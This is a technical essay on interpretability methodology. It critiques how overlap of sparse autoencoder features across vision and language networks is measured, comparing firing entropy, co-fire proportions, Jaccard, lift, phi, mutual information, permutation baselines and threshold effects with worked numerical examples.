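In 1953 Duncan and Davis worked out what can be inferred from margins. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, reproduce their example of 409,853 employed women in Chicago in 1940, of whom 33,674 worked in domestic service and 27,601 were nonwhite. From these totals alone, the number of nonwhite women in domestic service could have been anything from 0 to 27,601, which is none of them or all of them. The range is narrow for white women, who made up 93% of the total. At least 6,073 of them (1.6%) must have worked in domestic service, because there were too few nonwhite women to fill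 all the jobs, and at most 33,674 (8.8%) could have.

These are the same Fréchet bounds that apply to two networks, with women in place of inputs. The bounds are useless for the small group, though they help with the group that includes nearly everyone, and sparse features are like the small group because they fire on few inputs.

No published paper appears to make this criticism of firing entropy directly. The nearest thing is Thasarathan and colleagues' own caveat.

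### Filling in the cells by assumption

More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Cho and Manski show this for elections, where researchers know how many votes each candidate received in a precinct and how many voters belonged to each racial group, but not how each group voted. With two groups and two candidates, each additional precinct adds one equation and two unknowns. Likewise, a larger sample of images makes estimates of a feature's firing rates more precise but leaves just as many cells of its joint table undetermined.

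Researchers must make assumptions to get a single answer. Cho and Manski order the available methods by how much they assume, from methods that assume nothing and give a range, as Duncan and Davis's did, to methods that assume enough to give an exact figure, which will mislead researchers if the assumption is false. Goodman studied one such assumption in 1953, that members of a racial group vote in a similar way in every precinct. Someone who takes equal counts as evidence of shared use also assumes that networks which fire a feature equally often fire it on the same inputs.

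Neuroscientists who start from firing rates alone assume instead that neurons fire independently. In *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons*, Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2013) recorded up to 120 neurons in a salamander's retina during films of natural scenes. They divided time into 20-millisecond steps and noted which neurons fired in each. They modeled the patterns with the maximum entropy method, which selects the least structured probability distribution that reproduces a chosen set of measurements. If the only measurements are the neurons' average firing rates, each neuron in that distribution fires independently of the others.

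For three networks with 500 firings each, the method predicts 1.25 co-fires. Anyone who knows only the counts and wants to assume as little else as possible should therefore expect almost no overlap, whereas identical sets would produce 500 co-fires. But independence is only a default, and real systems can be far from it. In the salamander's retina, for example, neurons were far from independent even in groups of ten.

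Pairwise counts narrow the possibilities, but with more than two networks they still don't determine the joint table. Suppose that in the example with 500 firings each, every pair of networks fires together on exactly 25 patches, as independence predicts. The number of patches on which all three fire can still be anything from 0 to 25. It is 0 if the patches shared by each pair don't overlap with those shared by the other pairs, and 25 if every pair shares the same patches.

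Albanna, Hillar and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum and Maximum Entropy Distributions for Binary Systems with Known Means*, prove that this freedom becomes very large as the number of units grows. They measure it by the entropy of the whole firing pattern, which is high when the pattern is hard to predict and is a different quantity from firing entropy. Consider 100 units that each fire half the time. If they fire independently, like coin tosses, the pattern has an entropy of 100 bits. If they all fire together or not at all, the entropy is 1 bit, although the firing rates are the same. Even if every pair must fire together a quarter of the time, as independent units would, their bounds show that some distribution meeting these conditions has an entropy of less than 9 bits.

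Political scientists have to work from marginal totals because ballots are secret, but researchers with a shared dictionary can observe the joint counts directly if they run the networks on paired inputs.

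## Co-firing rates and what they repair

Several scores start from the co-fire count but divide it by different things, so they answer different questions.

### What each score measures

The co-fire count $C$ is hard to interpret on its own. Sixty co-fires are three quarters of a network's firings if it fires the feature 80 times, but less than 1% if it fires the feature 10,000 times. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore divide the count by the network's own number of firings, which gives the co-fire proportion (CFP):

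$$\mathrm{CFP}_i = \frac{C}{n_i}$$

Network $i$'s CFP is the share of its firings on which all the other networks also fire the feature. Each network has its own CFP because each has its own marginal count. In the earlier table of 1,000 patches, A fires the feature on 100, B on 80, and both on 60, so CFP is 0.6 for A and 0.75 for B.

A pairwise conditional rate is the share of network $i$'s firings on which network $j$ also fires, regardless of whether other networks fire. With two networks it equals CFP, and with more it is at least as high. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses the same ratio within a single network to measure how often one feature fires when another does. Across networks, someone who reuses A's label for B needs to know the share of B's firings on which A also fires, which is 0.75 here.

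The Jaccard index treats the two networks alike. Here it is $60 / (100 + 80 - 60) = 0.5$. Using politicians' votes as an example, *Constructing Social Networks From Binary Data* (2018) expresses the index as the probability that two politicians both vote yes, given that at least one of them does.

Unlike firing entropy, all the overlap scores collapse if we shuffle B's firings among the patches:

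| Score | What it measures | Original | After shuffling B (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing entropy | How evenly the firings divide between A and B | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Co-fire count | Patches on which both fire | 60 | 8 |
| CFP for A | Share of A's firings on which B fires | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| CFP for B | Share of B's firings on which A fires | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Jaccard index | Share of patches with any firing on which both fire | 0.50 | 0.05 |

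The overlap scores also differ across the three arrangements of 500 firings that have the same firing entropy. CFP is 1 for the identical sets, 0.0025 on average for the independent sets and 0 for the disjoint sets.

A separate CFP for each network helps when one network uses a feature more broadly than another. In the earlier example of dogs and Dalmatians, CFP is 0.1 for A, which fires on all the dogs, and 1 for B. The Jaccard index is 0.1. It would also be 0.1 if each network fired on 550 patches and they had 100 in common, but both CFPs would then be 0.18. The pair of CFPs therefore distinguishes a subset from a partial overlap.

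Neuroscientists also face unequal counts when they measure whether two neurons fire at the same moment. *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* reports simulations in which the rate of injected coincidences stayed constant while the gap between the two neurons' firing rates grew. One standard correlation score fell steeply, because it can reach 1 only if both neurons fire equally often. The paper proposes dividing the score by the highest value the counts allow.

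The number of co-fires can't exceed the smaller of the two counts. Dividing co-fires by that count gives the overlap coefficient, which *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) lists alongside the Jaccard index as a way to compare SAE features. The coefficient is 1 for the Dalmatians, but it is also 1 if B fires the feature only once, on a patch where A fires it too.

All these scores are informative only if each network selects its own features, since joint selection guarantees the overlap. Ognev and colleagues considered a Jaccard index for several networks, which is the probability that all of them fire a feature divided by the probability that any of them does. They rejected it because it reflects the selection mechanism instead of the features. Each encoder in the vision dictionary selects its own features, so the dictionary's CFPs do not have this problem.

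Training can also raise the Jaccard index directly. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* includes a continuous version of the index in its loss. For each patch and pair of networks, this version sums the smaller of the two activations over all features and divides by the sum of the larger ones. A high Jaccard index in such a dictionary is therefore weaker evidence that the networks already shared the features.

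### Co-fire proportions in the vision dictionary

Thasarathan and colleagues ranked the features by energy, their measure of how much a feature contributes to reconstructing a network's activations, and plotted CFP for the top 1,000 in each network. They write in the text that about the first 100 features co-fire 50 to 80% of the time, but in the figure's caption they write that the first 200 co-fire 60 to 80% of the time. Either way, a small core of features co-fires most of the times it fires, and CFP declines gradually further down the ranking. The average CFP is 0.266 for DINOv2, 0.344 for SigLIP and 0.326 for ViT.

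If these averages cover the 1,000 plotted features, and the first 100 average about 0.65, the other 900 average about 0.22 for DINOv2, 0.31 for SigLIP and 0.29 for ViT.

The co-firing rates look much less like evidence of a universal dictionary than the firing entropies did. More than 1,000 features had a firing entropy of about 1, but when the average high-energy feature fires in one network, it is inactive in at least one of the other two 66 to 73% of the time. The high-entropy and high-energy groups may not contain the same features, so we can't tell from these averages how many features at peak entropy have a low CFP. A plot of each feature's entropy against its CFP would show that.

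The average CFP can be low even when two of the three networks have a lot in common. If two networks fire a feature on identical patches and the third never fires it, CFP is 0 for both. Features like this pull the averages down, and they probably make up much of the second entropy peak.

### Do SigLIP and ViT share more with each other?

The averages do not establish that SigLIP and ViT share more concepts. Thasarathan and colleagues take DINOv2's lower average to suggest that they do, and say that DINOv2's architecture and training may explain it.

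For any one feature, the co-fire count is the same for all three networks. The ratio between two networks' CFPs therefore depends only on their marginal counts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{CFP}_i}{\mathrm{CFP}_j} = \frac{C/n_i}{C/n_j} = \frac{n_j}{n_i}$$

Suppose the three networks fire a feature together on 200 patches, and their counts are 750 for DINOv2, 580 for SigLIP and 610 for ViT. The CFPs are then 0.27, 0.34 and 0.33, almost exactly the published averages. DINOv2 has the lowest CFP only because it fires the feature most often. The firing entropy of these counts is 0.99, so a small imbalance is enough to produce this gap.

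If TopK gives each network the same number of active features per patch, DINOv2 cannot fire every feature more often than the other networks. The networks then have the same total number of firings, so dividing total co-fires by total firings gives the same result for each. In Ognev and colleagues' dictionary, for example, four language models that each select 128 features share an average of 59 at each position, so this pooled proportion is 0.46 for all four. Differences between average CFPs come from how each network distributes its firings among the features and from which features the average includes.

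The second of these matters for the vision dictionary because each average covers that network's own top features. DINOv2's list may include some of the perspective features that rarely fire in the other two networks. Those features would have a CFP close to 0, which would lower DINOv2's average and reflect a real difference between the networks. But the published averages do not separate this difference from the effect of unequal counts.

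Even a real difference of this kind would not show that SigLIP and ViT agree with each other, because a co-fire requires all three networks. Here are two invented ways to fill in the joint table for the feature with counts of 750, 580 and 610:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three fire | 200 | 200 |
| Only DINOv2 and SigLIP fire | 300 | 0 |
| Only SigLIP and ViT fire | 0 | 300 |
| Only DINOv2 fires | 250 | 550 |
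| Only SigLIP fires | 80 | 80 |
| Only ViT fires | 410 | 110 |
| **CFP (DINOv2, SigLIP, ViT)** | **0.27, 0.34, 0.33** | **0.27, 0.34, 0.33** |
| **Jaccard, DINOv2 and SigLIP** | **0.60** | **0.18** |
| **Jaccard, SigLIP and ViT** | **0.20** | **0.72** |

In case 1, SigLIP overlaps far more with DINOv2 than with ViT, and the reverse is true in case 2, even though all three CFPs are the same in both cases. The CFPs set a minimum for the pairwise rates. For example, ViT must fire on at least 34% of SigLIP's firings, but the true figure is 34% in case 1 and 86% in case 2. To find out which networks share the most, a researcher has to compute the overlap for each pair.

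### Do important features co-fire more?

Thasarathan and colleagues also compared each feature's co-fire count with its energy. The correlation was 0.63 over all features and 0.89 for those with at least 1,000 co-fires. They conclude that the most important features are also highly universal.

They define the energy of feature $k$ as

$$\mathrm{Energy}(k) = \left\| \bar{z}_k\, d_k \right\|^2$$

where $\bar{z}_k$ is the feature's average activation over all inputs and $d_k$ is its decoder vector. The average includes the inputs on which the feature is silent. If those count as zero, $\bar{z}_k$ is the firing rate multiplied by the average activation when the feature fires. Papadimitriou and colleagues, who use the average activation itself as energy, describe it as measuring "how strongly and frequently a concept is used".

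Energy therefore grows with the square of the firing rate if everything else stays the same. The co-fire count also tends to grow with the firing rate, because it equals the number of firings multiplied by CFP. The two can be strongly correlated even if the more important features are less widely shared. Here are three invented features that have equally long decoder vectors and are equally active when they fire:

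| Firings | CFP | Co-fires | Energy (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 400 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.3 | 600 | 4 |
| 4,000 | 0.2 | 800 | 16 |

The correlation between co-fires and energy is 0.94, although the feature with the most energy has the lowest CFP.

The higher correlation of 0.89 has a further problem, because it covers only features with at least 1,000 co-fires. A feature with high energy but few co-fires would be evidence against the conclusion, but this minimum excludes such features before the calculation.

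Other evidence, such as the CFP curve, suggests that the link is partly real. CFP adjusts for the number of firings and is still highest for the features with the most energy.

Papadimitriou and colleagues found something similar when they trained SAEs of 4,096 features on the same network from different random seeds. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one and averaged the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. The average was about 0.16 over all features, but 0.92 for the 512 with the most energy, which held 99% of the total. Unlike a co-fire count, this similarity does not rise automatically with the firing rate. However, the experiment compares seeds rather than networks, and features that fire often also get more training.

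Ognev and colleagues tested more directly how useful shared features are. At each text position, they reconstructed each model's activations from only the features that all four models had selected independently, an average of 59 out of 128. These features explained 72.5% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for all 128. The same number of each model's strongest features explained 74.6%, only slightly more.

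Important features are probably more widely shared, but neither 0.63 nor 0.89 is a good estimate of how strong the link is. A better test would compare energy with CFP among features that fire about equally often.

### Frequent features overlap by accident

CFP and the Jaccard index can both be high for networks that use a feature without any relation to each other. Suppose two networks each fire a feature on 9,000 of 10,000 inputs, and their firings are independent. They are expected to fire together on $9{,}000 \times 9{,}000 / 10{,}000 = 8{,}100$ inputs, which gives

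$$\mathrm{CFP} = \frac{8{,}100}{9{,}000} = 0.9, \qquad J = \frac{8{,}100}{9{,}000 + 9{,}000 - 8{,}100} = 0.82$$

Both scores are higher than for the feature with 60 co-fires, even though the networks were strongly dependent there and are unrelated here. The scores would be high even if the networks' firing overlapped as little as possible. By the Fréchet bounds, the networks must fire together on at least 8,000 inputs, so the Jaccard index cannot fall below 0.8.

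If independent networks all fire a feature at the same rate $f$, the expected CFP is $f$ for two networks and $f^2$ for three, and the Jaccard index for two networks is about $f/(2-f)$.

| Firing rate | CFP, two networks | CFP, three networks | Jaccard, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

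A firing rate of 90% is extreme for an SAE, but rates of 10 to 50% are not unusual. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied such features in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others promote words that begin with a particular letter, and one for "R" fires on 16% of tokens. When the researchers removed these features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned almost no frequent features. This suggests that such features reflect something in the model itself, so researchers cannot simply discard them as errors.

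Chance overlap is unlikely to explain the whole core of the vision dictionary. If three networks fired a feature independently, each would have to fire it on 71% of patches to reach a CFP of 0.5. With a hundred such features, an average of 71 would be active on each patch in each network. But chance overlap could still account for some of the most frequent features, and the published averages do not adjust for it.

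Neuroscientists routinely make such an adjustment. *Homophilic wiring principles underpin neuronal network topology in vitro* uses a coincidence score that subtracts the share of recording time covered by the other neuron's firings. In the example with 9,000 firings, the equivalent step would subtract 0.9 from a CFP of 0.9, leaving zero.

For rare features the problem is the reverse, because unrelated firing sets almost never overlap. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a type of SAE whose decoder vectors are mostly zeros with an ordinary SAE. It counts a feature as new if its Jaccard index with every feature of the ordinary SAE is below 0.1. For each feature, the researchers also drew 20 random firing sets of the same size, and these routinely fell below 0.1 too. Rarity therefore inflated the number of new features, although the real features still overlapped with those of the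 ordinary SAE more than random sets of the same size did.

### When one network is silent

The co-fire count is very sensitive to a single exception because it requires every network to fire. If three of four networks fire a feature on the same inputs and the fourth never fires it, the co-fire count is 0. It is also 0 if all four fire the feature on entirely different inputs.

One alternative is to compute the Jaccard index for each pair of networks and average the results. Another is a $k$-of-$M$ version, which divides the number of inputs on which at least $k$ of the $M$ networks fire by the number on which at least one does. With $k = M$ this is the ordinary Jaccard index for all the networks. The table compares these scores for three invented features, with 500 firings in every network that uses the feature:

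| | A, B and C identical, D silent | A and B identical, C and D identical elsewhere | All four disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing entropy | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard, all four networks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average pairwise Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| At least three of four | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| At least two of four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Firing entropy is lowest for the feature on which three networks agree perfectly, and the Jaccard index across all four networks is the same for all three features. The $k$-of-$M$ scores show how many networks agree but not which ones. Pairwise scores show which ones, but averaging them loses that information. The number of pairwise scores to report also grows, from three for three networks to 45 for ten.

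Ognev and colleagues report that when each model selects 128 features on its own, two models share an average of 78.0 at a given position, and all four share 59.0. Any other model therefore selects about 61% of a given model's features. If the three others did so independently, all three would select $0.61^3$, or 23%, of those features, about 29. The observed 59 is about twice that, which means that the models mostly agree on the same features.

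They also counted how many of the 50 positions where a feature fires most strongly are the same across models. The median was 37 for pairs of models and 26 for all four, but the second figure covers a smaller set of features that every model uses fairly often.

All-network scores also make it hard to compare dictionaries for different numbers of networks, since adding a network can remove co-fires but never create them. Ognev and colleagues trained four further dictionaries, each leaving out one of the four models. As the researchers expected, the three models in each of these shared more features per position, 68.5 to 75.0 compared with 59.0 for all four models. But pairwise overlap was also higher, at 80.9 to 85.9 compared with 78.0, and nothing in the definition of that score makes it depend on the number of models. The pairwise figures therefore show, as the all-network scores cannot,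 that part of the difference is between the dictionaries themselves.

Pairwise scores can also reveal problems other than a silent network. When Ognev and colleagues trained SPARC on the same four language models and let each model select features independently, Gemma used only 7,719 different features, while OLMo-2 used 31,097. At least 23,378 features, 71% of the dictionary, therefore never fired in all four models at once in that sample.

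The pairs that included Gemma had a median of 32 to 34 of their 50 strongest positions in common, while the pairs without it had a median of 0, so Gemma does not explain the low agreement. Gemma's pairs covered only about 7,000 frequently used features, on which the models agreed. The other pairs covered 15,000 to 28,000 features, most of them rare, and on most of these even two models did not agree.

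## Overlap expected by chance, thresholds and sample size

Frequent features overlap by chance, so several scores compare the observed number of co-fires with the number expected from the firing rates alone. These scores have their own weaknesses, and they also depend on how the researcher defines firing and on the number of inputs sampled.

### Lift and the phi coefficient

The earlier formula for the expected co-fires of two independent networks extends to $M$ networks:

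$$E = N \prod_{i=1}^{M} \frac{n_i}{N}$$

Lift is the observed number of co-fires divided by the expected number, $C/E$. A lift of 1 means that the networks fire together as often as expected by chance. The logarithm of the lift is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). In base 2, PMI is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the lift.

The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation between two columns of 1s and 0s that record where each network fires:

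$$\phi = \frac{N C - n_A n_B}{\sqrt{n_A (N - n_A)\, n_B (N - n_B)}}$$

It is 0 when the co-fires equal the expected number, and 1 only when the two firing sets are identical.

Suppose two networks each fire a feature on 100 of 10,000 inputs and share 50 of them. The expected number of co-fires is $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$, so the lift is 50 and the PMI is 5.6 bits. Phi is $490{,}000 / 990{,}000 = 0.49$. The table compares this pair with some others, all for 10,000 inputs:

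| Counts | Co-fires | Expected | Lift | PMI (bits) | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 5.6 | 0.49 |
| 9,000 and 9,000 | 8,100 | 8,100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 6.6 | 0.10 |
| 50 and 500 | 50 | 2.5 | 20 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| 100 and 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $-\infty$ | −0.01 |

Both scores correctly show no overlap beyond chance for the unrelated networks with 9,000 firings each. But lift is hard to compare between features, because it cannot exceed $N$ divided by the larger count. Two networks in which a feature fires on exactly the same 5,000 inputs have a lift of only 2.

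Rare features can have a high lift from a single co-fire. If a feature fires ten times in each of two networks, one co-fire gives a lift of 100, twice that of the pair with 50 co-fires. Unrelated networks would produce at least one co-fire about 1% of the time. In a dictionary of 32,768 such features, about 330 would therefore reach a lift of 100 or more by chance. A researcher who ranked features by lift would find many of these near the top.

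Phi is less sensitive to a single co-fire, but unequal counts limit how high it can go. If $n_A$ is the smaller count, the highest possible value is

$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{n_A (N - n_B)}{n_B (N - n_A)}}$$

If a feature fires 50 times in one network and 500 times in the other, phi is only 0.31 even when all 50 firings are on inputs where the other network also fires it. For rare features, the maximum phi is close to $\sqrt{n_A / n_B}$. Suvorikova and colleagues found the same square root for a general feature that splits into specific ones. Dividing phi by its maximum would give 1 in this example, but the result would have the same weakness as the overlap coefficient when a feature fires only once in one network.

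In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained SAEs with a penalty intended to stop a single feature from blending several meanings, and used phi to compare their features with those of ordinary SAEs. In the language model Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary SAE had a feature for the word "flash". The penalised SAE had one feature for sudden flashes, with a phi of 0.857 to the original, and another for the Adobe Flash software, with a phi of 0.173. Levinson attributes the low value to how rarely the software feature fires. A feature that fired on 3% of the original feature's inputs and nowhere else would have a phi of about 0.173, so the software feature could fire only on inputs where the original also fires.

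Levinson also writes that "firing-rate changes alone cannot move" phi. This holds for independent features, whose phi stays at 0, but not for related ones, because firing rates limit how high phi can go. This probably doesn't affect the main result, a 7.5% drop in the average absolute phi between features of an SAE for GPT-2 large, because the penalised and ordinary SAEs had the same average firing rate and similar distributions of rates.

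At the other end of the scale, phi barely separates features that never fire together from features that fire independently. In the last row of the table, the networks never fire together, but phi is only −0.01. Of the roughly 209 million feature pairs in Levinson's GPT-2 SAE, 75.7% had a negative phi, and the median was −0.0005. The average feature in that SAE fires on 64 of every 20,480 tokens, and two features that fire at that rate cannot have a phi below about −0.003.

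Lift is 0 for disjoint sets and 1 for independent ones, but it separates the two reliably only when there are enough data. If one co-fire is expected by chance, unrelated networks produce none about 37% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time if five are expected. For a feature that fires on 0.1% of inputs in each of two networks, five expected co-fires require five million inputs.

### Permutation tests

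A permutation test shows how much the overlap varies by chance. The researcher shuffles B's column of firings many times, which leaves the marginal counts unchanged, and counts the co-fires each time. The p-value is the proportion of arrangements, including the original, that have at least as many co-fires as the original.

For the pair with 100 firings each, fewer than 4 shuffles in 1,000 would produce five or more co-fires, so 50 co-fires would be far too many to attribute to chance if the inputs were independent. But neighbouring tokens and image patches are not independent. A feature for French text may fire on every token of a French document, and a feature for sky may fire on every patch in the top half of a photograph.

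Suppose the 10,000 tokens come from 100 documents of 100 tokens each. A feature fires throughout one document in network A and throughout one independently chosen document in network B. The expected number of co-fires is still 1, but there is now a 1% chance that the two documents are the same and the overlap is 100 tokens. Shuffling single tokens would almost never produce an overlap that large, so the test would wrongly make it look like overwhelming evidence of agreement.

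The remedy is to shuffle whole documents or images. The test pairs B's entire record for one document with A's record for another, which keeps each network's runs of firings intact. The documents must be the same length, so a researcher may first have to cut them into pieces of the same size.

Shuffling whole documents also preserves each token's position. If a feature in each network fires only on the first token of every document, every shuffle produces the same perfect overlap, so the observed overlap looks no greater than chance. In a Llama 3.1 model, Delisle and Tan (2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*) found 62 features that fire almost exclusively on the token that marks the beginning of a text. Only 3% of these had a counterpart with a similar decoder vector in an SAE trained from another seed. Such features would overlap almost perfectly across SAEs even when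 their decoder vectors differ. That overlap would exceed chance if single tokens were shuffled, but not if whole documents were.

### Baselines matched to firing rates

Ognev and colleagues tested overlap with the same shuffle they used for balanced use. It swaps features of similar frequency instead of reordering inputs, so every firing stays in its document and position, but the pairs of features compared across models change. The test shows whether feature 512 in one model matches feature 512 in another better than it matches a different feature of similar frequency.

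In 100 such permutations, the models agreed on about 3 of 128 features per position, compared with 59 for the real dictionary. If all 32,768 features fired equally often and independently, all four models would agree on an average of only 0.000008 features per position. Frequent features probably account for most of the difference between 0.000008 and 3, since they coincide far more often than average ones. None of the 100 permutations matched the real dictionary on any of the main scores, so the p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, the lowest that 100 permutations can give.

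Ognev and colleagues also give a formula for the 50 positions where a feature fires most strongly. If each of $M$ models chose its 50 positions independently, the expected number in common would be

$$50 \left(\frac{50}{N}\right)^{M-1}$$

With 100,000 positions, the overlap expected by chance is 0.025 for two models and practically zero for four. The observed medians of 37 and 26 are far higher, but almost any relation between the features would produce an overlap that exceeds such a low chance level. Separate SAEs whose features were matched afterwards by correlation provide a more demanding baseline, with a median overlap of 15 of 50. The shared dictionary's median of 37 is about two and a half times as high.

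A baseline can also change how we interpret a low overlap. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* counted a feature as new if its Jaccard index with every feature of an ordinary SAE was below 0.1. Rarity inflated this count, because two independent firing sets of equal size would reach 0.1 only if each covered about 18% of the inputs, and few features fire that often. In the version with seven nonzero numbers per decoder vector, 85% of the features counted as new, compared with 97% of random firing sets of the same sizes. With 200 nonzero numbers, the percentages were 60% and 100%. The paper's main text places the seven-number result above the random baseline, but the figures in its appendix show the opposite. The features that counted as new had a median firing rate of 0.8 to 1.0%, while those with a Jaccard index above 0.5 had a median of at least 2.5%.

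Random sets show what unrelated features would score, but even two SAEs of the same type differ. When the paper compared two ordinary SAEs trained from different seeds, 68% of the features counted as new. Compared with that baseline, the sparse design adds about 17 percentage points to the share of new features in the seven-number version. It adds nothing in the 200-number version, where fewer features were new than between the two ordinary SAEs.

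### How certain is the overlap?

A permutation test can show that networks overlap more than expected by chance, but it does not show how precise the overlap estimate is. A million tokens from 500 documents may contain much less information than a million independent tokens.

Suvorikova and colleagues treat the document as the unit of sampling. They use a bootstrap, drawing documents with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, then recomputing the scores. Repeating this many times gives a confidence interval. When they compare several SAEs, they draw the same documents for every pair, because an unusual document affects all the comparisons. Their score measures how differently two SAEs distribute their activity, but a researcher could compute an interval for a CFP or a Jaccard index in the same way.

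In a synthetic test with known true values, the 95% bootstrap intervals contained those values 94.5 to 95.5% of the time. The intervals were much less reliable when rare documents had a large effect. Suppose one document in 1,000 strongly affects a score, and the sample has 1,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of these rare documents, in which case no bootstrap sample can contain them either. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the interval can then shrink to a single wrong value. This problem is most likely for features that fire in only a handful of documents.

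The bootstrap also treats the trained SAEs as fixed. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared five SAEs of a very small language model on stories about animals and stories about families, disagreement between seeds was higher on the family stories. The standard error of that difference was 0.0018 from the choice of documents but 0.0038 from the choice of training seeds. An interval that accounts only for the choice of documents would have been much too narrow for a claim about SAEs in general.

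### Thresholds change the table

Every number in a joint table depends on what counts as a firing. In some SAEs, whether a feature fires on a token also depends on the other tokens in the same batch. A BatchTopK SAE, for example, keeps the largest activations across the whole batch, with an average of $k$ per token, rather than keeping $k$ for each token.

With $k = 2$ and a batch of two tokens, the SAE keeps the four largest activations in the batch. If the first token has activations of 9, 8 and 7 and the second has 6 and 5, the SAE keeps 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the feature with an activation of 5 does not fire. If the second token instead shares a batch with one whose activations are 3, 2 and 1, the SAE keeps 6, 5, 3 and 2, so the same feature fires on the same token.

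Under BatchTopK, whether a feature fires depends on the rest of the batch, so co-fire counts would be impossible to reproduce exactly without the same batches. Levinson therefore uses 5 million tokens to calibrate a fixed threshold for each feature, so that it fires about as often as it did under BatchTopK. Levinson then counts co-fires on 35 million new tokens, where each firing depends only on the feature's own activation.

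Using the same threshold for two networks can also mislead, because their activations can have different scales. Suppose a feature's activation in B is always exactly half its activation in A, where it exceeds 1 on 1,000 inputs and exceeds 2 on 300 of those. A common threshold of 1 gives counts of 1,000 in A and 300 in B, and a Jaccard index of 0.3. With a threshold of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, the two firing sets are identical and the index is 1.

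Choosing thresholds that make every network fire the feature equally often would avoid the problem of scale, but it would also fix the firing entropy at 1, so the entropy could no longer measure how evenly the networks use the feature. Levinson's calibration does not equalize firing rates across networks, because it matches each feature to its own earlier firing rate.

### Small samples misclassify rare features

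Requiring a feature to fire a minimum number of times makes the results sensitive to sample size. Only 22% of the features that Ognev and colleagues first classified as specific to one model kept that label in their larger sample.

Sampling error alone can cause many such changes. Suppose a feature's true firing rate in one model is 0.12%, just above the threshold of 0.1%. If tokens were independent, the measured rate would fall below the threshold about 18% of the time with 20,000 tokens, but only about 3% of the time with 100,000. The real sampling error is probably larger because firings cluster in documents. If chance pushed the measured rates in the other three models below the threshold, the feature would look specific to one model.

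The results depend on the threshold however large the sample is, and a feature whose true rate is exactly at a threshold of 0.1% will pass about half the time. It would be safer to report the counts with their uncertainty, or to leave features near the threshold unclassified. Small samples also bias estimates of mutual information upwards.

Rare features can dominate an average over the dictionary even though they account for few firings. Ognev and colleagues measured how strongly each feature's activations correlate across models when each model selects its own features. The correlation was close to zero for 925 features, which were 3.4% of those measured but only 0.1% of all selections. The models selected them a median of 76 times in 300,000 positions, compared with 1,359 times for features with a correlation above 0.5. The features above 0.5 made up 86% of features and 96% of selections.

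The choice of features can therefore change a comparison between dictionaries. When Ognev and colleagues restricted each dictionary to its 13,065 most frequently selected measurable features, SPARC's median overlap of the 50 strongest positions rose from 0 to 19, while their own dictionary's median rose only from 31.5 to 33.

### Do frequent features recur across seeds?

Frequency is also related to whether a feature reappears when a researcher retrains an SAE. Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs on Pythia 160M, then extended the comparison to nine. About 35% of the features in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

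Paulo and Belrose then counted how often each feature of one SAE fired in 10 million tokens. The most frequent features recurred in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest recurred in none. Between these extremes, though, many features without a counterpart fired more often than features that all nine SAEs shared. Chance overlap cannot explain the link with frequency, because Paulo and Belrose matched features by their encoder and decoder vectors, not by where they fire. Rare features may recur less because they receive less training.

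Features that recur across training seeds are not necessarily the important ones. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse a language model predicts the next token when they set the feature to zero. They expected the most important features to recur most reliably. But in GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

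Delisle and Tan traced the failure of the most important features to recur across training runs to a few extremely large activations, which cause a single direction to carry up to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE can reconstruct that direction with one feature or with several whose other components cancel out, and each training run finds a different combination. When they removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. The rate for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%, so the dominant direction explains why the most important features failed to recur but not why so many ordinary features also fail to recur.

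## Mutual information and total correlation

Lift and PMI compare the observed number of co-fires with the expected number, but they use only one cell of the joint table. Mutual information (MI) makes the same comparison in all four cells and averages the results, so it also includes inputs on which only one network fires or neither does. Total correlation (TC) extends MI to three or more networks. Both are zero when the networks fire a feature independently and positive otherwise.

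### The entropy of one network's firings

For a given feature and network, every input is either a firing or not. If the feature fires on a share $p$ of the inputs, the entropy of this yes-or-no variable is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A feature's entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about whether it fires on an input. The entropy is 1 bit if the feature fires on half of the inputs, 0.47 bits at 10%, 0.081 bits at 1% and 0.011 bits at 0.1%. A rare feature has low entropy because guessing that it doesn't fire is nearly always right.

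Firing entropy uses the same formula, but its categories are the networks. Here the categories are firing and not firing, and each network has its own entropy. If a feature fires on 100 of 1,000 patches in network A and on 80 in network B, the firing entropy is 0.99, while the networks' individual entropies are 0.469 and 0.402 bits. With ten times as many patches and the same counts, the firing entropy would still be 0.99, but the individual entropies would drop to 0.081 and 0.067 bits.

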